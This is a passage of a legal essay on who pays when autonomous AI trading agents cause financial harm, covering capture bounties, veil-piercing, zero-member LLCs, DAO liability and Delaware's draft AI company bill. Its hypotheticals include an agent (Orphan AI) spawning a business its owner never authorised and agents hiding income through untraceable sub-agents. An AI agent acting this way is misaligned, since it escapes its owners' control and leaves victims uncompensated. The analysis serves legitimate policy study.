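These laws clearly reach only $0.3 million of the test agent's $3.0 million, the balance at the US exchange. If the stablecoin issuer is also a holder, they could reach $2.1 million in total. They cannot reach the $0.9 million in bitcoin. The state cannot take even the exchange balance as long as the exchange treats the agent's trades as customer activity.

In version A, the exchange's records would show an English company at an English address. The exchange's home state might take the balance on the ground that English law gives the Crown title to such property instead of holding it for the owner. As the new owner, the Crown could then claim the $0.3 million from the state. If the victims had the company restored first, its liquidator could make the claim instead and share the money among them. They would get at most 6 cents for each dollar lost.

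In version B, the balance would go to the state listed in the exchange's records, even if the address was made up. If there was no address, the exchange's state of incorporation would take the money and probably keep it for good, because no one could prove ownership.

As with bona vacantia, the victims could not claim the money just because the agent had harmed them. Unless they could show that particular coins in the account were theirs, they would need a judgment against the owner, whom nobody in version B can name.

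## Giving the agent to whoever takes control of it

A state cannot use unclaimed-property law to collect bitcoin from a wallet whose key only an AI agent has. Another approach is to make anyone who takes control of an ownerless agent its owner. In the version Fagan proposes, an owner who can be traced keeps the agent and whatever it earns. If no owner can be traced, the first person to take control becomes the owner and must then pay the agent's taxes and answer for the harm it does. If an agent costs more to capture than it is worth, the government or a charity can offer a bounty.

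### Tax-free services from an agent nobody owns

The proposal responds to Cowen's worry that people will renounce their agents so they can use the services tax-free. Cowen notes in *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023) that a business could even deduct the cost of building the agent before giving it up. This becomes more tempting as engineers get better at making agents do what people want, because someone who gives up a reliable agent loses very little.

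Fagan's example is a service that prepares simple tax returns. Suppose its owner makes $100,000 a year and pays 25% in tax. An ownerless agent offering the same service would keep the $25,000 and could use it to undercut the taxed business.

Cowen proposed taxing the agents' work and having them file returns. Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025), in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, would also make autonomous AI a separate taxpayer. The places where its users live would collect the tax, at a rate that rose with the harm the AI did. But they expect a corporate owner to put the AI into a separate company, and an agent whose owner has vanished has no one to do that. Fagan also warns that an agent with legal personality could hide its income by working through other agents that nobody could trace to it, and he would rather find a person to tax.

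Under his approach, openly renouncing an agent should achieve nothing, because people can still trace it to its former owner. The owner would also have to hide the connection, and would then risk losing the agent to a stranger.

### Parent, Orphan AI and Orphan, Inc.

When an agent is traceable, Fagan relies on accession, the rule that whoever owns a cow also owns its calf. His example is Parent, the company whose agent starts a business of its own. Parent builds the agent, Orphan AI, to search patent records for new inventions that would link existing ones. Parent's employees patent the inventions, and Orphan AI markets the licences. Parent takes the income and is responsible for what Orphan AI does, whether the law treats the software as a tool or as an agent with authority to act for the company.

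Orphan AI then finds inventions that Parent doesn't know about and creates another program to exploit them. The new business, Orphan, Inc., keeps the profits. Existing law barely allows a company with no people behind it, so Fagan has to assume that the law has changed.

He still gives Orphan, Inc. and its profits to Parent. His closest comparison is with mixed goods, where the law gives a product made from two people's materials to the person who supplied the more valuable part. By that test, building Orphan AI counts for more than the searching and selling that Orphan AI did. The philosopher David Hume suggested other tests, including which part has the more "separate and independent" existence, and that one might favor Orphan, Inc.

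Fagan favours Parent on economic grounds. Parent and Orphan, Inc. would use the same code to make the same profit, so society would gain nothing by siding with Orphan, Inc. and would lose some of Parent's investment. To protect that investment in full, he would give Parent all the profits rather than divide them.

Owning the profits does not automatically make Parent liable for the harm. A negligence claim could fail if Parent could not have foreseen or prevented the creation of Orphan, Inc. Fagan suggests that courts could apply strict liability. If they did not, Parent could collect the business's profits without being liable to its victims.

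### First possession of an untraceable agent

The law has long given wild animals to whoever catches them. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court awarded a fox to the man who killed it, although another man's hounds were already chasing it. Fagan would similarly give an untraceable agent on a cloud server to the first person to get decrypted access and take custody of it. He likes this test because one "either has control of the code or not", which is easy to check.

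The cloud company would not usually become the owner, since it did nothing to attract the agent and has no special reason to improve it. If an untraceable agent appears on a start-up's own server, though, Fagan would give it to the start-up, much as a landowner gets the bees that nest on the land. The start-up could then switch off a harmful agent. But the same rule could make someone the owner of an agent that had broken into their computer, and perhaps liable for harm they had nothing to do with.

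Fagan prefers a race because it produces an owner quickly. The winner doesn't have to be the best person to run the agent, because they can sell it to someone who is. But a race wastes the effort of everyone who loses.

Makers couldn't recover an agent they lost by accident, which could discourage people from building agents. Fagan thinks this effect is small because makers rarely expect to lose one. In his example, a maker will spend 91 to build an agent worth 100. A maker who sees a 10% chance of losing the agent values it at only 90 and won't build it. A law that encouraged strangers to capture agents would make that risk harder to ignore.

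Some agents, such as those that send phishing emails, might be very hard to break into and have too little money to make the effort worthwhile. Fagan would therefore offer a bounty to the first person to take custody of a malicious agent or destroy it. Government investigators could compete too, and if they won, nobody would have to pay the bounty.

### A New York claim to 3.8 million bitcoin

A lawsuit in New York is testing whether people can come to own digital assets they have merely located. In March 2026, someone using the name Noah Doe and two Wyoming companies asked a court to declare that they owned many dormant bitcoin wallets. Galaxy Research's *‘Salmon Brothers’ Client Sues to Claim Legal Ownership of Satoshi’s Coins* (2026) reports that the claim now covers 39,069 addresses with about 3.8 million bitcoin, worth $293.5 billion in May.

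The claimants rely on New York's lost-property law. They gave the police USB drives listing the addresses and sent each address a message on the blockchain. By Galaxy Research's count, the average address holds about $7.5 million, but the claimants say each was worth less than $10 when they found it because the coins might be impossible to recover. The valuation matters because a finder can get title to something worth less than $10 after a year, while the police must hold anything worth $5,000 or more for three years.

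The claimants have no keys, so they could not move the coins even if they won, though they could show the judgment to an exchange if the coins turned up there. Baker McKenzie's *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026) points out that abandonment typically requires intending to give up ownership. The owner of a dormant wallet may have died, lost the key or decided to wait. The claimants dropped 424 addresses that showed activity. On 16 November 2026, with the case unresolved, someone moved 75 bitcoin from an address still on the list, according to EconoTimes' *New York Lawsuit Lists Bitcoin (BTC) Address That Sent 75 BTC* (2026).

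### Break-ins and staged abandonment

The New York claimants would lose under Fagan's rule because they control nothing. But requiring control encourages hacking. Fagan acknowledges that American law and cloud companies' contracts prohibit hacking, and says they could change to permit the capture of untraceable agents.

Anyone trying to capture an ownerless agent would first need to know which agents have no owner. An ownerless agent's wallet looks the same on a blockchain as anyone else's, and the agent may be trading all day, so inactivity wouldn't identify it either. Whoever moved the 2,323 bitcoin in the *Yuen* case could claim to have mistaken them for an agent's money. A court could decide which agents may be captured and license people to capture them. That would protect ordinary owners, but it would also warn a hidden owner to move the money first.

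A hidden owner could also join the race to take control of the agent, and would probably win. Suppose the maker in version B has a secret copy of the key. After the agent has caused $5.0 million of losses, the maker could pretend to find it and gain $3.0 million and a clean title. If there were a bounty, the maker could claim that too, and might build harmful agents just to catch them.

Parliament could bar makers and their associates from claiming, but in version B nobody knows who the maker is. Requiring claimants to prove how they gained access to the agent would be more useful. A specialist could produce records of weeks of work, while a maker who had used a spare key would have to fake them.

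The early internet had a similar problem with domain names, which went to the first person to register them. Speculators registered the names of well-known businesses and tried to sell them to those businesses at high prices. Fagan describes how the courts, and then Congress in 1999, gave trademark owners a better claim to the names.

### The state's competing claim

In version A, the Crown owned the money from the day the company dissolved, so anyone who took it would be taking Crown property. English law gives finders some protection. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy who had found a jewel won his claim against a goldsmith who refused to return the stones. But the true owner's rights override a finder's, and in version B the true owner is probably the hidden maker. England would need a new statute to adopt Fagan's rule.

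Fagan thinks the state should not own untraceable agents by default, because the state gains no control until someone secures the agent, and without rivals it has little reason to hurry. This argument is good for bitcoin, which no company can hand over. It is weaker for the test agent's stablecoins and exchange balance, because the state may be able to get those from the issuer and the exchange without anyone breaking into the agent.

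The state can also claim the property but reward the finder. In the UK, anyone who recovers a shipwreck must report it to an official called the Receiver of Wreck. If no owner proves a claim within a year, the wreck normally goes to the Crown and the person who recovered it gets a payment.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses a similar idea, the "digital salvage" of dormant coins. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out a wallet's private key from its public key, a related number that many addresses reveal when coins are spent from them. A government could then use the private key to move the coins into its own custody. The paper treats salvage, treasure trove and escheat as useful precedents, but finds that none fits as it stands. Such a computer might recover the test agent's $0.9 million in bitcoin.

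### Whether the taker inherits past harm

Fagan wants an owner who can "assume liability", but he does not distinguish harm the agent did before its capture from harm it does afterwards. The test agent holds $3.0 million, and its victims have lost $5.0 million. If the taker must repay that loss, capturing the agent leaves the taker $2.0 million worse off, before expenses. If the taker owes the victims nothing, the taker keeps the $3.0 million and the victims go unpaid.

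A bounty could make the agent worth taking despite the debt if it covered both the $2.0 million gap and the cost of the capture. Suppose four equally skilled specialists compete and each spends $200,000. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so the winner must clear at least $800,000 for the attempt to be worthwhile. The bounty must therefore be at least $2.8 million. If the winner can't get the bitcoin and collects only $2.1 million, the minimum rises to $3.7 million.

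The state would then be paying part of the victims' compensation through a stranger, who might take the bounty and go bankrupt. It would be safer to pay the victims directly. Even a large bounty might also fail to attract the specialists, because more victims could come forward after the capture.

A better rule would make the taker liable for past harm only up to the value of what they captured, much as a dead person's debts are paid only from the estate. The victims would get the agent's money, and the bounty would need to cover only the $800,000.

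| What the taker owes for past harm | Smallest bounty if the taker gets $3.0 million | Smallest bounty if the taker gets $2.1 million | What victims get for each dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | Nothing |
| Up to the value captured | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | 60 cents, or 42 cents without the bitcoin |
| The full $5.0 million | $2.8 million | $3.7 million | $1, if the taker pays |

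These figures apply if the victims can prove their claims and taxpayers fund the bounty. If a $0.8 million bounty came out of the agent's money instead, the victims would get 44 cents on the dollar, or 26 cents without the bitcoin.

That would be a poor bargain if the issuer and the exchange would hand over their $2.1 million anyway. The specialists would then add only the $0.9 million in bitcoin, and after the bounty the victims would be $100,000 better off, or 2 cents in the dollar. Such a bounty would make sense mainly if capturing the agent also stopped it from doing more harm.

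### What the taker does with the agent

The rule gives someone the power to stop the agent and, if they are liable for what it does next, a reason to supervise it. But nobody vets the person who takes control first. That person may be a criminal who wants to use the agent, or may live somewhere that does not enforce English or American judgments. A Cayman trust company, by contrast, can lose its licence and has an enforcer watching it.

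If the dissolution in version A made the agent untraceable, and so open to capture, the founders would be the most likely to take control of it, because they may still have the server password. If whoever took control did not inherit liability for past harm, the founders could dissolve the company, leave its debts behind and take back the money. The Crown's title currently prevents this, so a new statute giving the agent to whoever takes control would have to exclude the founders by name or by their connection to the company.

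Capturing an agent may not stop it, because software can run in several places at once, and someone who has decrypted one copy may not know about the others. Even a captor with access to the server might be unable to read a sealed key. A bounty scheme could address some of these problems by paying part of the reward for access to the code and the rest after the captor had moved the coins to a court-controlled wallet and shown that the agent had stopped trading.

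## Companies, and making the people behind them pay

Nobody would need to pay a stranger to capture the test agent if its victims could collect from the people who set it up. In version A those people are the two founders, but they built the agent through a company, and limited liability means they don't owe the company's debts. If the founders paid $1,000 for their shares and the company owes $5.0 million, they lose the $1,000 and keep their houses.

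A court can sometimes set aside a company's limited liability and make the people behind the company pay what it owes. This is called veil-piercing. People who run a business together without forming a company don't have that protection, and several American judges have recently applied this rule to groups that run blockchain software.

### Why shareholders do not usually pay

English law has treated a company as separate from its owners since *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), even if one person owns and controls all of it. The separation can hurt owners too. In *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925), the owner of a timber company insured its timber in his own name. When the timber burned, the insurers did not have to pay him because the company owned the timber.

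The main argument for limited liability is that people will put money into risky but worthwhile businesses if they can't lose everything they own. It also lets them buy a few shares without checking how rich the other shareholders are. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, adds that creditors who choose to deal with such a company can raise their prices or ask for security. People the company injures by accident can do neither, so they bear part of the cost of the business. Most of the test agent's victims are in that position.

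Limited liability does not protect founders from claims about their own carelessness, but those claims are hard to win when the loss is purely financial. If a court pierced the corporate veil, the victims would still have to prove that the company owed them something, but not that the founders personally did.

### Evasion and concealment in English law

The leading English case, *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), arose from a divorce. A judge had ordered Michael Prest, an oil trader, to pay his former wife £17.5 million. Prest had hidden his finances and ignored court orders. Two of his companies owned seven properties in the UK, and the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether it could give them to her.

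In the main judgment, Lord Sumption separated two ideas that earlier judges had treated as one, using words such as "sham" and "facade". The first, which he called evasion, applies when a person who already has a legal duty deliberately uses a company to avoid it. In *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), a former managing director had promised not to compete with his old employer, then did so through a new company. The Court of Appeal ordered both to stop. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell a property, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled. The judge ordered the company to hand it over to the buyer.

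The law is simpler when someone uses a company to conceal who is acting or who owns something, because the court can look behind the company for the facts. One director, for example, arranged for a secret profit to go to his offshore company. He had to account for the money because the company had received it on his behalf, and Lord Sumption thought the result would have been the same if the director's uncle had received it.

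Courts pierce the veil only in cases of evasion, where a person uses a company to evade a duty they already had. Letting a company take on a debt in the first place is not an abuse, because "that is what incorporation is all about". Lord Sumption thought this applied equally to debts owed to people who had never agreed to deal with the company. Mrs Prest still won, because the companies held the properties on trust for her husband.

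Because of that result, the court did not need to discuss piercing, and Lady Hale doubted that every case would fit Lord Sumption's categories. But the restrictive approach has lasted. In *Hurstwood Properties v Rossendale Borough Council* (2021), landlords leased empty buildings to shell companies, which became liable for the local property tax and then went into liquidation or were struck off. The Supreme Court refused to pierce the veil because the landlords had no existing liability for the tax when they granted the leases. It let the councils continue with a different argument about the meaning of the tax statute.

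### The American test

American courts are more willing to pierce the corporate veil, though the details vary by state. The lawyers Huelskamp and Ao write in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* that a claimant must generally show that the owners dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence. The claimant must also show that the owners used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this caused harm. Courts often call such a company its owner's "alter ego".

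Owners often dominate small companies, and that alone does not make them liable for their companies' debts. Jimerson Firm's *Alter Ego Liability When Florida Courts Ignore Your LLC* (2026) quotes the Florida Supreme Court's rule requiring "improper conduct". An owner who pays household bills from the company's account, for example, gives a creditor some evidence of it.

Thompson was the first to count the results on a large scale. He collected 1,583 reported cases decided up to 1985 and found that courts had pierced the veil in 636 of them. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, a later study from the Wake Forest Law Review, used much the same method on a random sample of 198 cases from 2006 to 2014.

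| | Thompson, cases to 1985 | *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015), cases from 2006 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 40% pierced | 35% pierced |
| Company with one individual shareholder | 50% | 45% |
| Claims based on a contract | 42% | 32% |
| Claims for a wrong such as negligence | 31% | 16% |
| Court found that the owner had misled someone | 94% | 73% |
| Court found the owner's and company's affairs intertwined | 85% | 89% |
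| Court found too little capital | 73% | 83% |
| Court found that the company had ignored formalities | 67% | 81% |

*If the Veil Doesn't Fit* pooled its sample with two earlier ones to cover thirty years, and found that courts pierced the corporate veil in 32.5% of 662 cases. None of these studies found a court piercing the veil of a publicly traded company.

A new claimant can't treat these figures as the odds of winning. Thompson warns that many decisions go unreported, most cases settle, and many disputes never reach a court. Owners who know they have drained a company may pay early, so their cases aren't counted. Some of the findings are also close to circular. In his sample, courts pierced the veil in 96% of the cases where they called a company an alter ego, but judges use that label to announce the decision, and it doesn't explain why they made it.

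The figures for wrongs such as negligence surprised scholars, who had expected judges to be kinder to accident victims than to lenders who could have protected themselves. But the later sample has only 32 such cases, and courts pierced the corporate veil in five. When the legal scholar Peter Oh counted fraud claims separately, he found that courts pierced more often for these wrongs than for contracts, 53% against 46%. More recently, Barnard and Oh used language models to classify opinions in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* and concluded that the conventional wisdom "was not so wrong after all". So the test agent's victims can't infer much from the low figures, except that being an innocent stranger does not guarantee success.

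### What drives the decisions

Macey and Mitts (2014), in *Finding Order in the Morass*, think judges usually reach sensible results but explain them badly. They say courts pierce the veil for one of three reasons: to carry out the purpose of a statute, to deal with owners who misled people into giving credit, or to stop owners from favouring themselves or particular creditors when a company cannot pay everyone. They treat ignored formalities and thin capital only as signs that one of these problems may be present.

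Macey and Mitts tested their theory on 9,380 opinions. They classified 1,000 by hand and trained a program to classify the rest, with an estimated accuracy of 77%, against about 33% for guessing. They then measured how strongly particular phrases were associated with the outcome. The average score was 1.62 for phrases about bankruptcy, 1.32 for statutes, 1.07 for misrepresentation and 0.44 for too little capital. A phrase can predict a ruling without being the reason for it. Macey and Mitts also chose which phrases to put in each group, which favors their theory, although a method that grouped phrases automatically found similar themes.

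Macey and Mitts found no decision that rested on thin capital alone. This is consistent with the high success rate of piercing claims against thinly funded companies, because other misconduct may have been present in the same cases. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing claims, and judged that in about three-quarters of them the court could rationally have found deception or improper removal of the company's assets.

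If a company with $3.0 million causes $5.0 million of harm, the shortfall alone is unlikely to make its owners personally liable. Evidence that they had been moving the company's profits into their own wallets might be enough. The founders' bank records are therefore more useful to an AI agent's victims than the agent's trading logs.

### An LLC with nobody in it

Veil-piercing works only if there is someone behind the company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law may already allow a company with no one behind it. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a popular and very flexible type of business whose owners are called members.

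Suppose a programmer forms an LLC and is its only member. She signs an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, requiring the LLC to do whatever a certain program decides. She transfers the program and its money to the LLC, then resigns. The LLC still exists, and its only instructions are to follow the program. Because the LLC is a legal person, the software can in effect own property, make contracts and go to court in the LLC's name, even though it is not a legal person itself.

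The obvious obstacle is section 701 of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted. Under that section, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern answers that most of the act consists of default rules, which an operating agreement can replace. The act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change includes a court's power to dissolve an LLC in certain cases, but not the 90-day rule. The programmer could therefore write an agreement under which the LLC continues indefinitely without members.

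Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that courts interpret a statute as a whole and in light of its purpose, and that legislatures writing rules for small businesses did not intend to give machines legal personality. The act gives this argument some support. It defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and the 2013 version lets people with a right to the LLC's payouts bring in a new member during the 90 days, which appear to be a short period for finding a replacement.

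As a fallback, Bayern suggests that the programmer form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each LLC always has a member, so the 90-day rule does not apply. A judge who disliked the first arrangement would probably dislike this one too, though it would be harder to say which words of the act it broke. No court seems to have ruled on either. An LLC must also keep a registered agent to receive legal papers and must usually file regular reports, and a state can dissolve one that stops. Software could pay a firm to do this for years, provided the firm did not ask who its client was.

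If Scherer is right, the victims may benefit. Dissolving an American LLC starts its winding up, in which someone collects the assets and pays creditors before owners. If no member is left, the last member's legal representative can do this, or a court can appoint someone. In England, dissolution comes after winding up.

If Bayern is right, the LLC would own the agent and its money, so the agent would legally have an owner. The agent's victims could sue the LLC and collect from its assets, which is more than they can do in version B. But they couldn't collect more than those assets, because the LLC would have no owners to pursue.

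### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts Bayern's argument and finds it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicts that companies with no human controllers will do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial work, because their advantage over companies run by people is greatest there. Software that runs a fraud doesn't fear prison as a person would. A company also gives the software an identity under which it can trade and build up wealth without revealing that no person is in charge.

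LoPucki doubts that governments could prevent this. Companies can move their registration to another jurisdiction quickly, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to turn them away. American states also don't usually know who controls the companies they register. A federal law was meant to give the Treasury this information, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. An English company, by contrast, must have at least one human director, and directors now have to verify their identities.

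A criminal's software does not need a company, however. The test agent can trade bitcoin with only a key, and a human criminal can already hide behind a shell company and a paid nominee. Fagan cites Bayern's related point that banks could let accounts deal with each other on proof of a passcode, without any named person. A company matters most where software needs a bank account, a lease or a contract with a cautious business. A company would also give victims and regulators a name to put on a court order, unlike an anonymous wallet.

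### Organisations that never formed a company

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain. People who hold its tokens can vote, usually with one vote per token. Many DAOs never registered as a company. If people run a business together for profit and don't choose another legal form, the law usually treats them as partners, and each partner can be liable for all of the business's debts. Some DAO organisers seem to have hoped instead that nobody would be responsible if they didn't register.

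In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, settled a case against the company bZeroX and its two founders over unlawful trading in digital assets. The founders had handed control of their trading software to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* notes that the settlement order described the DAO as an "unincorporated association". The CFTC took the view that token holders who voted were members of the association and personally liable for its debts, but no judge had tested that view.

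The CFTC also sued Ooki DAO itself. In December 2022, a federal judge in California held that it could be sued as an unincorporated association under the state's law. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and an order to shut down its website. The judgment did not order any individual token holder to pay.

In the next case, *Sarcuni v bZx DAO*, users sued the people behind the DAO for negligence after a hacker tricked a developer into giving up access to private keys and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency from them. In March 2023, another federal judge in California refused to throw out the claim that token holders were partners in the DAO and so were liable for its negligence. At that stage the judge had to assume that the users' allegations were true, and did not decide whether anyone owed them money.

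The fullest discussion so far is in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Lido pools people's cryptocurrency, stakes it and keeps part of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss and sued Lido, arguing that it should have registered the tokens as securities. Two of Lido's three founders lived abroad and the third's whereabouts were unknown, so Samuels also sued four investment firms that had bought Lido tokens.

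A company called Dolphin told the court that Lido was only autonomous software, which nobody could sue. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, because the complaint said Lido did things that people do, such as making decisions by vote, keeping a treasury and hiring more than 70 people. California's definition of a partnership also applies "whether or not the persons intend to form" one. The judge let the claims against three of the four investors continue, because they had allegedly helped run Lido or said they would. He dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, for the time being, because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought tokens.

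This ruling, too, came before the court had considered any evidence. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the claim may still fail and raises the concern that people who buy tokens later could take on unlimited liability for old debts. California law reduces that danger, because a new partner is not personally liable for what the partnership owed before they joined. That rule does not protect a small holder who votes once and is then a partner when something goes wrong.

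The same reasoning could apply to people who share control of an AI agent. If forty token holders vote on an agent's trading strategy and divide its profits, a court could well treat them as partners. But Judge Chhabria was persuaded by facts about people, and an agent with no voters, staff or investors is much closer to the autonomous software that Dolphin described.

### The founders in version A

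The victims in version A would have to restore the company and prove that it owed them $5.0 million before the founders' protection would matter.

Under the rule in *Prest*, the founders would almost certainly keep it. They owed the victims no duty that the company helped them escape. They set up a business that ran up a debt. Dissolving the company frustrated, at most, claims against the company and not against the founders, though it may look like evasion.

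Slightly different facts could change this. If a court had ordered the founders to stop running the agent and they had transferred it to a new company to carry on, they would be in the same position as the managing director in *Gilford*. A court could then bind the new company by the same order. If instead the founders had used the agent's wallet as their own and the company had only held the money for them, the $3.0 million might belong to the founders, by the reasoning that helped Mrs Prest. It would then not have passed to the Crown, and the victims could reach it, but only with a judgment against the founders.

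Statutes offer better routes than piercing the corporate veil. A liquidator can ask the court to make directors contribute if they kept trading when they should have known that the company could not avoid insolvency. Since 2021, the government has been able to investigate the directors of dissolved companies without first restoring the companies to the register. It can have a director disqualified for misconduct and then seek compensation for creditors who lost money because of it. Both routes depend on what the directors did or should have known, so founders who closed an apparently healthy company before the losses began would have a good defence.

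An American court might be more receptive, especially if the founders had been taking the company's money. However, the agent's independence could help the founders. Under the alter ego test, the court considers whether the owners dominated the company, and founders who had not given the agent an instruction for years could argue that they did not. The court might reply that the founders had made the company an empty shell by leaving it with no working directors, but it would still need to find an improper purpose.

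If piercing did succeed, the victims could recover a good deal more. After a liquidator collected the $2.1 million in stablecoins and exchange funds, they would still be $2.9 million short, and the founders would owe the difference. If the founders had $500,000 between them, the victims would get 52 cents on the dollar before costs, instead of 42.

The founders would face a greater risk of personal liability if they had dissolved the company and carried on the business. English law, like California's, treats people who run a business together for profit as partners. If the two founders kept updating the agent and sharing its profits after the dissolution, each could therefore be liable for the whole loss from that period. The victims might then prefer not to restore the company, because restoring it could let the founders argue that the business had been the company's all along.

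Piercing the corporate veil would not put anyone in charge of the agent. It leaves a founder with a debt, usually years after the harm, and a founder who pays it may have no way to switch the agent off. The threat could make founders more careful, but mostly about how they run the company rather than what the agent does. A founder who keeps separate accounts, holds meetings and never takes money improperly is fairly safe, even if they have not looked at the agent's trades since releasing it.

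A legislature could make owners pay even if they did nothing wrong. Until 1931, as Thompson describes, a shareholder in a California company was liable for the same fraction of each debt as they held of its stock. Under a similar rule today, two equal founders would each owe $1.45 million of the $2.9 million shortfall, however well they had kept their accounts. They would have a strong reason to supervise the agent or insure against its losses. But some people would not start such a business, and others would sell their shares to someone with no money before trouble came.

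### Version B

In version B, the victims have no company to restore, no corporate veil to pierce and no partners to sue. A single hidden maker who never formed a company has no limited liability, and would be personally liable in full for any valid claim if anyone could find them. The concealment principle lets a judge look behind a company for the person who is really acting, but only if there is evidence that leads to someone, and in version B there is none.

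## New kinds of company run by an AI agent

If an AI agent works through a company that still exists and owns the money, people harmed by the agent can sue the company. Some lawyers and politicians therefore want a type of company designed for AI agents. The agent would make the daily decisions, while the company would own the assets and owe the debts. The agent would not become a legal person, so the idea may be compatible with the state laws that deny personhood to AI.

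Delaware has drafted a bill to allow companies run by AI agents. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that a ban on businesses run by AI would fail. They expect that, without a legal way to operate, these businesses would move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry.

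Argentina's president, Javier Milei, supports a similar bill. In the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), he argues that if these firms are riskier than others, it matters more that creditors can identify the assets behind them.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company and conduct its business. The AIC could own property, sue and be sued, and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It would have exactly one owner, called its member.

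AICs would at first exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state supervises businesses and exempts them from some rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice would choose the participants. An applicant could ask for an exemption from any state rule, but the agency responsible for the rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply.

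The draft closes the gap that Bayern found in ordinary LLC law. An AIC without a member dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change this. One AIC cannot own another, so two AICs could not own each other. But the draft does not expressly stop an AIC from acquiring the ordinary Delaware LLC that owns it, which would leave the two companies owning each other with no human owner. The committee could end such an arrangement if it found out.

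An AIC must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would set this minimum.

The test agent might fail this requirement despite its $3.0 million. Bitcoin does not count as cash, and a stablecoin probably doesn't either, because the definition covers only money, currency, bank balances and certain short-term securities. It also excludes any pledged or restricted bank balance, even though the safest place to keep money for victims is an account the agent cannot spend from.

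The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The member can read these records and must keep them for at least two years after the trial, and the state can demand them. The records would help victims prove what the agent did. But nobody has to read them while the agent is running, and no human could keep up with an agent that trades every second. The public could not check them either. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that many of the records companies submit to the state would be exempt from its freedom of information law.

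Victims would also find it easier to prove what the agent knew and intended, because a court would presume, much as Ayres and Balkin propose, that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. This could help with a claim such as fraud, which depends on the defendant's state of mind and can cover purely financial losses.

### When the member would have to pay

The member does not normally owe the AIC's debts. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection is the incentive to join the sandbox. The protection goes further than an ordinary LLC's. If the AIC had adequate capital when the agent acted, victims could not make the member pay merely by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent, as creditors often do when they try to pierce the corporate veil.

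The member is still liable for using the company to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law", which the draft defines to include breaches the member should have known about. The member is also liable for letting the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. Members also remain liable for their own conduct, so a victim could sue a member for careless supervision.

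The law professor Andrew Baker thinks the protection is too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But the draft also requires the member to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and lets the AIC's creditors enforce this duty, which could make the protection much less generous.

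Suppose the test agent's AIC has $3.0 million, no debts and a required minimum of $1.0 million. If it then owes victims $5.0 million, it needs more than $6.0 million to meet the capital test again. Read literally, the draft would make the member contribute more than $3.0 million, and the victims could recover the full $5.0 million.

However, the draft provides that a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" just for being a member. The member would argue that the duty to add money covers ordinary business needs, not a large claim for damages. The victims would reply that creditors' right to enforce the duty is of little use if it disappears when the company cannot pay them. Winning this argument would be worth $2.0 million to the victims, and the legislature could settle the question with one sentence.

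Even if the victims won this argument, they could collect only what the member had. The AIC provisions allow a human member, but the sandbox admits only organisations formed under Delaware law, so the member would be another company. That company must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to keep that capital. The AIC must also cover most legal costs and liabilities that the member incurs in that role, which could leave less for the victims.

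### Stopping an AIC

Every applicant must swear that it can terminate its agent, and must describe its emergency measures. The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, can immediately suspend a trial and order the AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the member is breaking the law, going beyond what the committee approved or harming Delaware's residents. A creditor can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that has too little capital or is acting unlawfully. A victim with a valid claim could therefore go to court before the agent had spent all its money.

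If the member dies or is dissolved, the AIC dissolves too. As with an ordinary LLC, someone must then pay its creditors before any money goes to the owner, but the last member's legal representative does not have to do this. Until that person or a court-appointed receiver acts, the software can keep trading.

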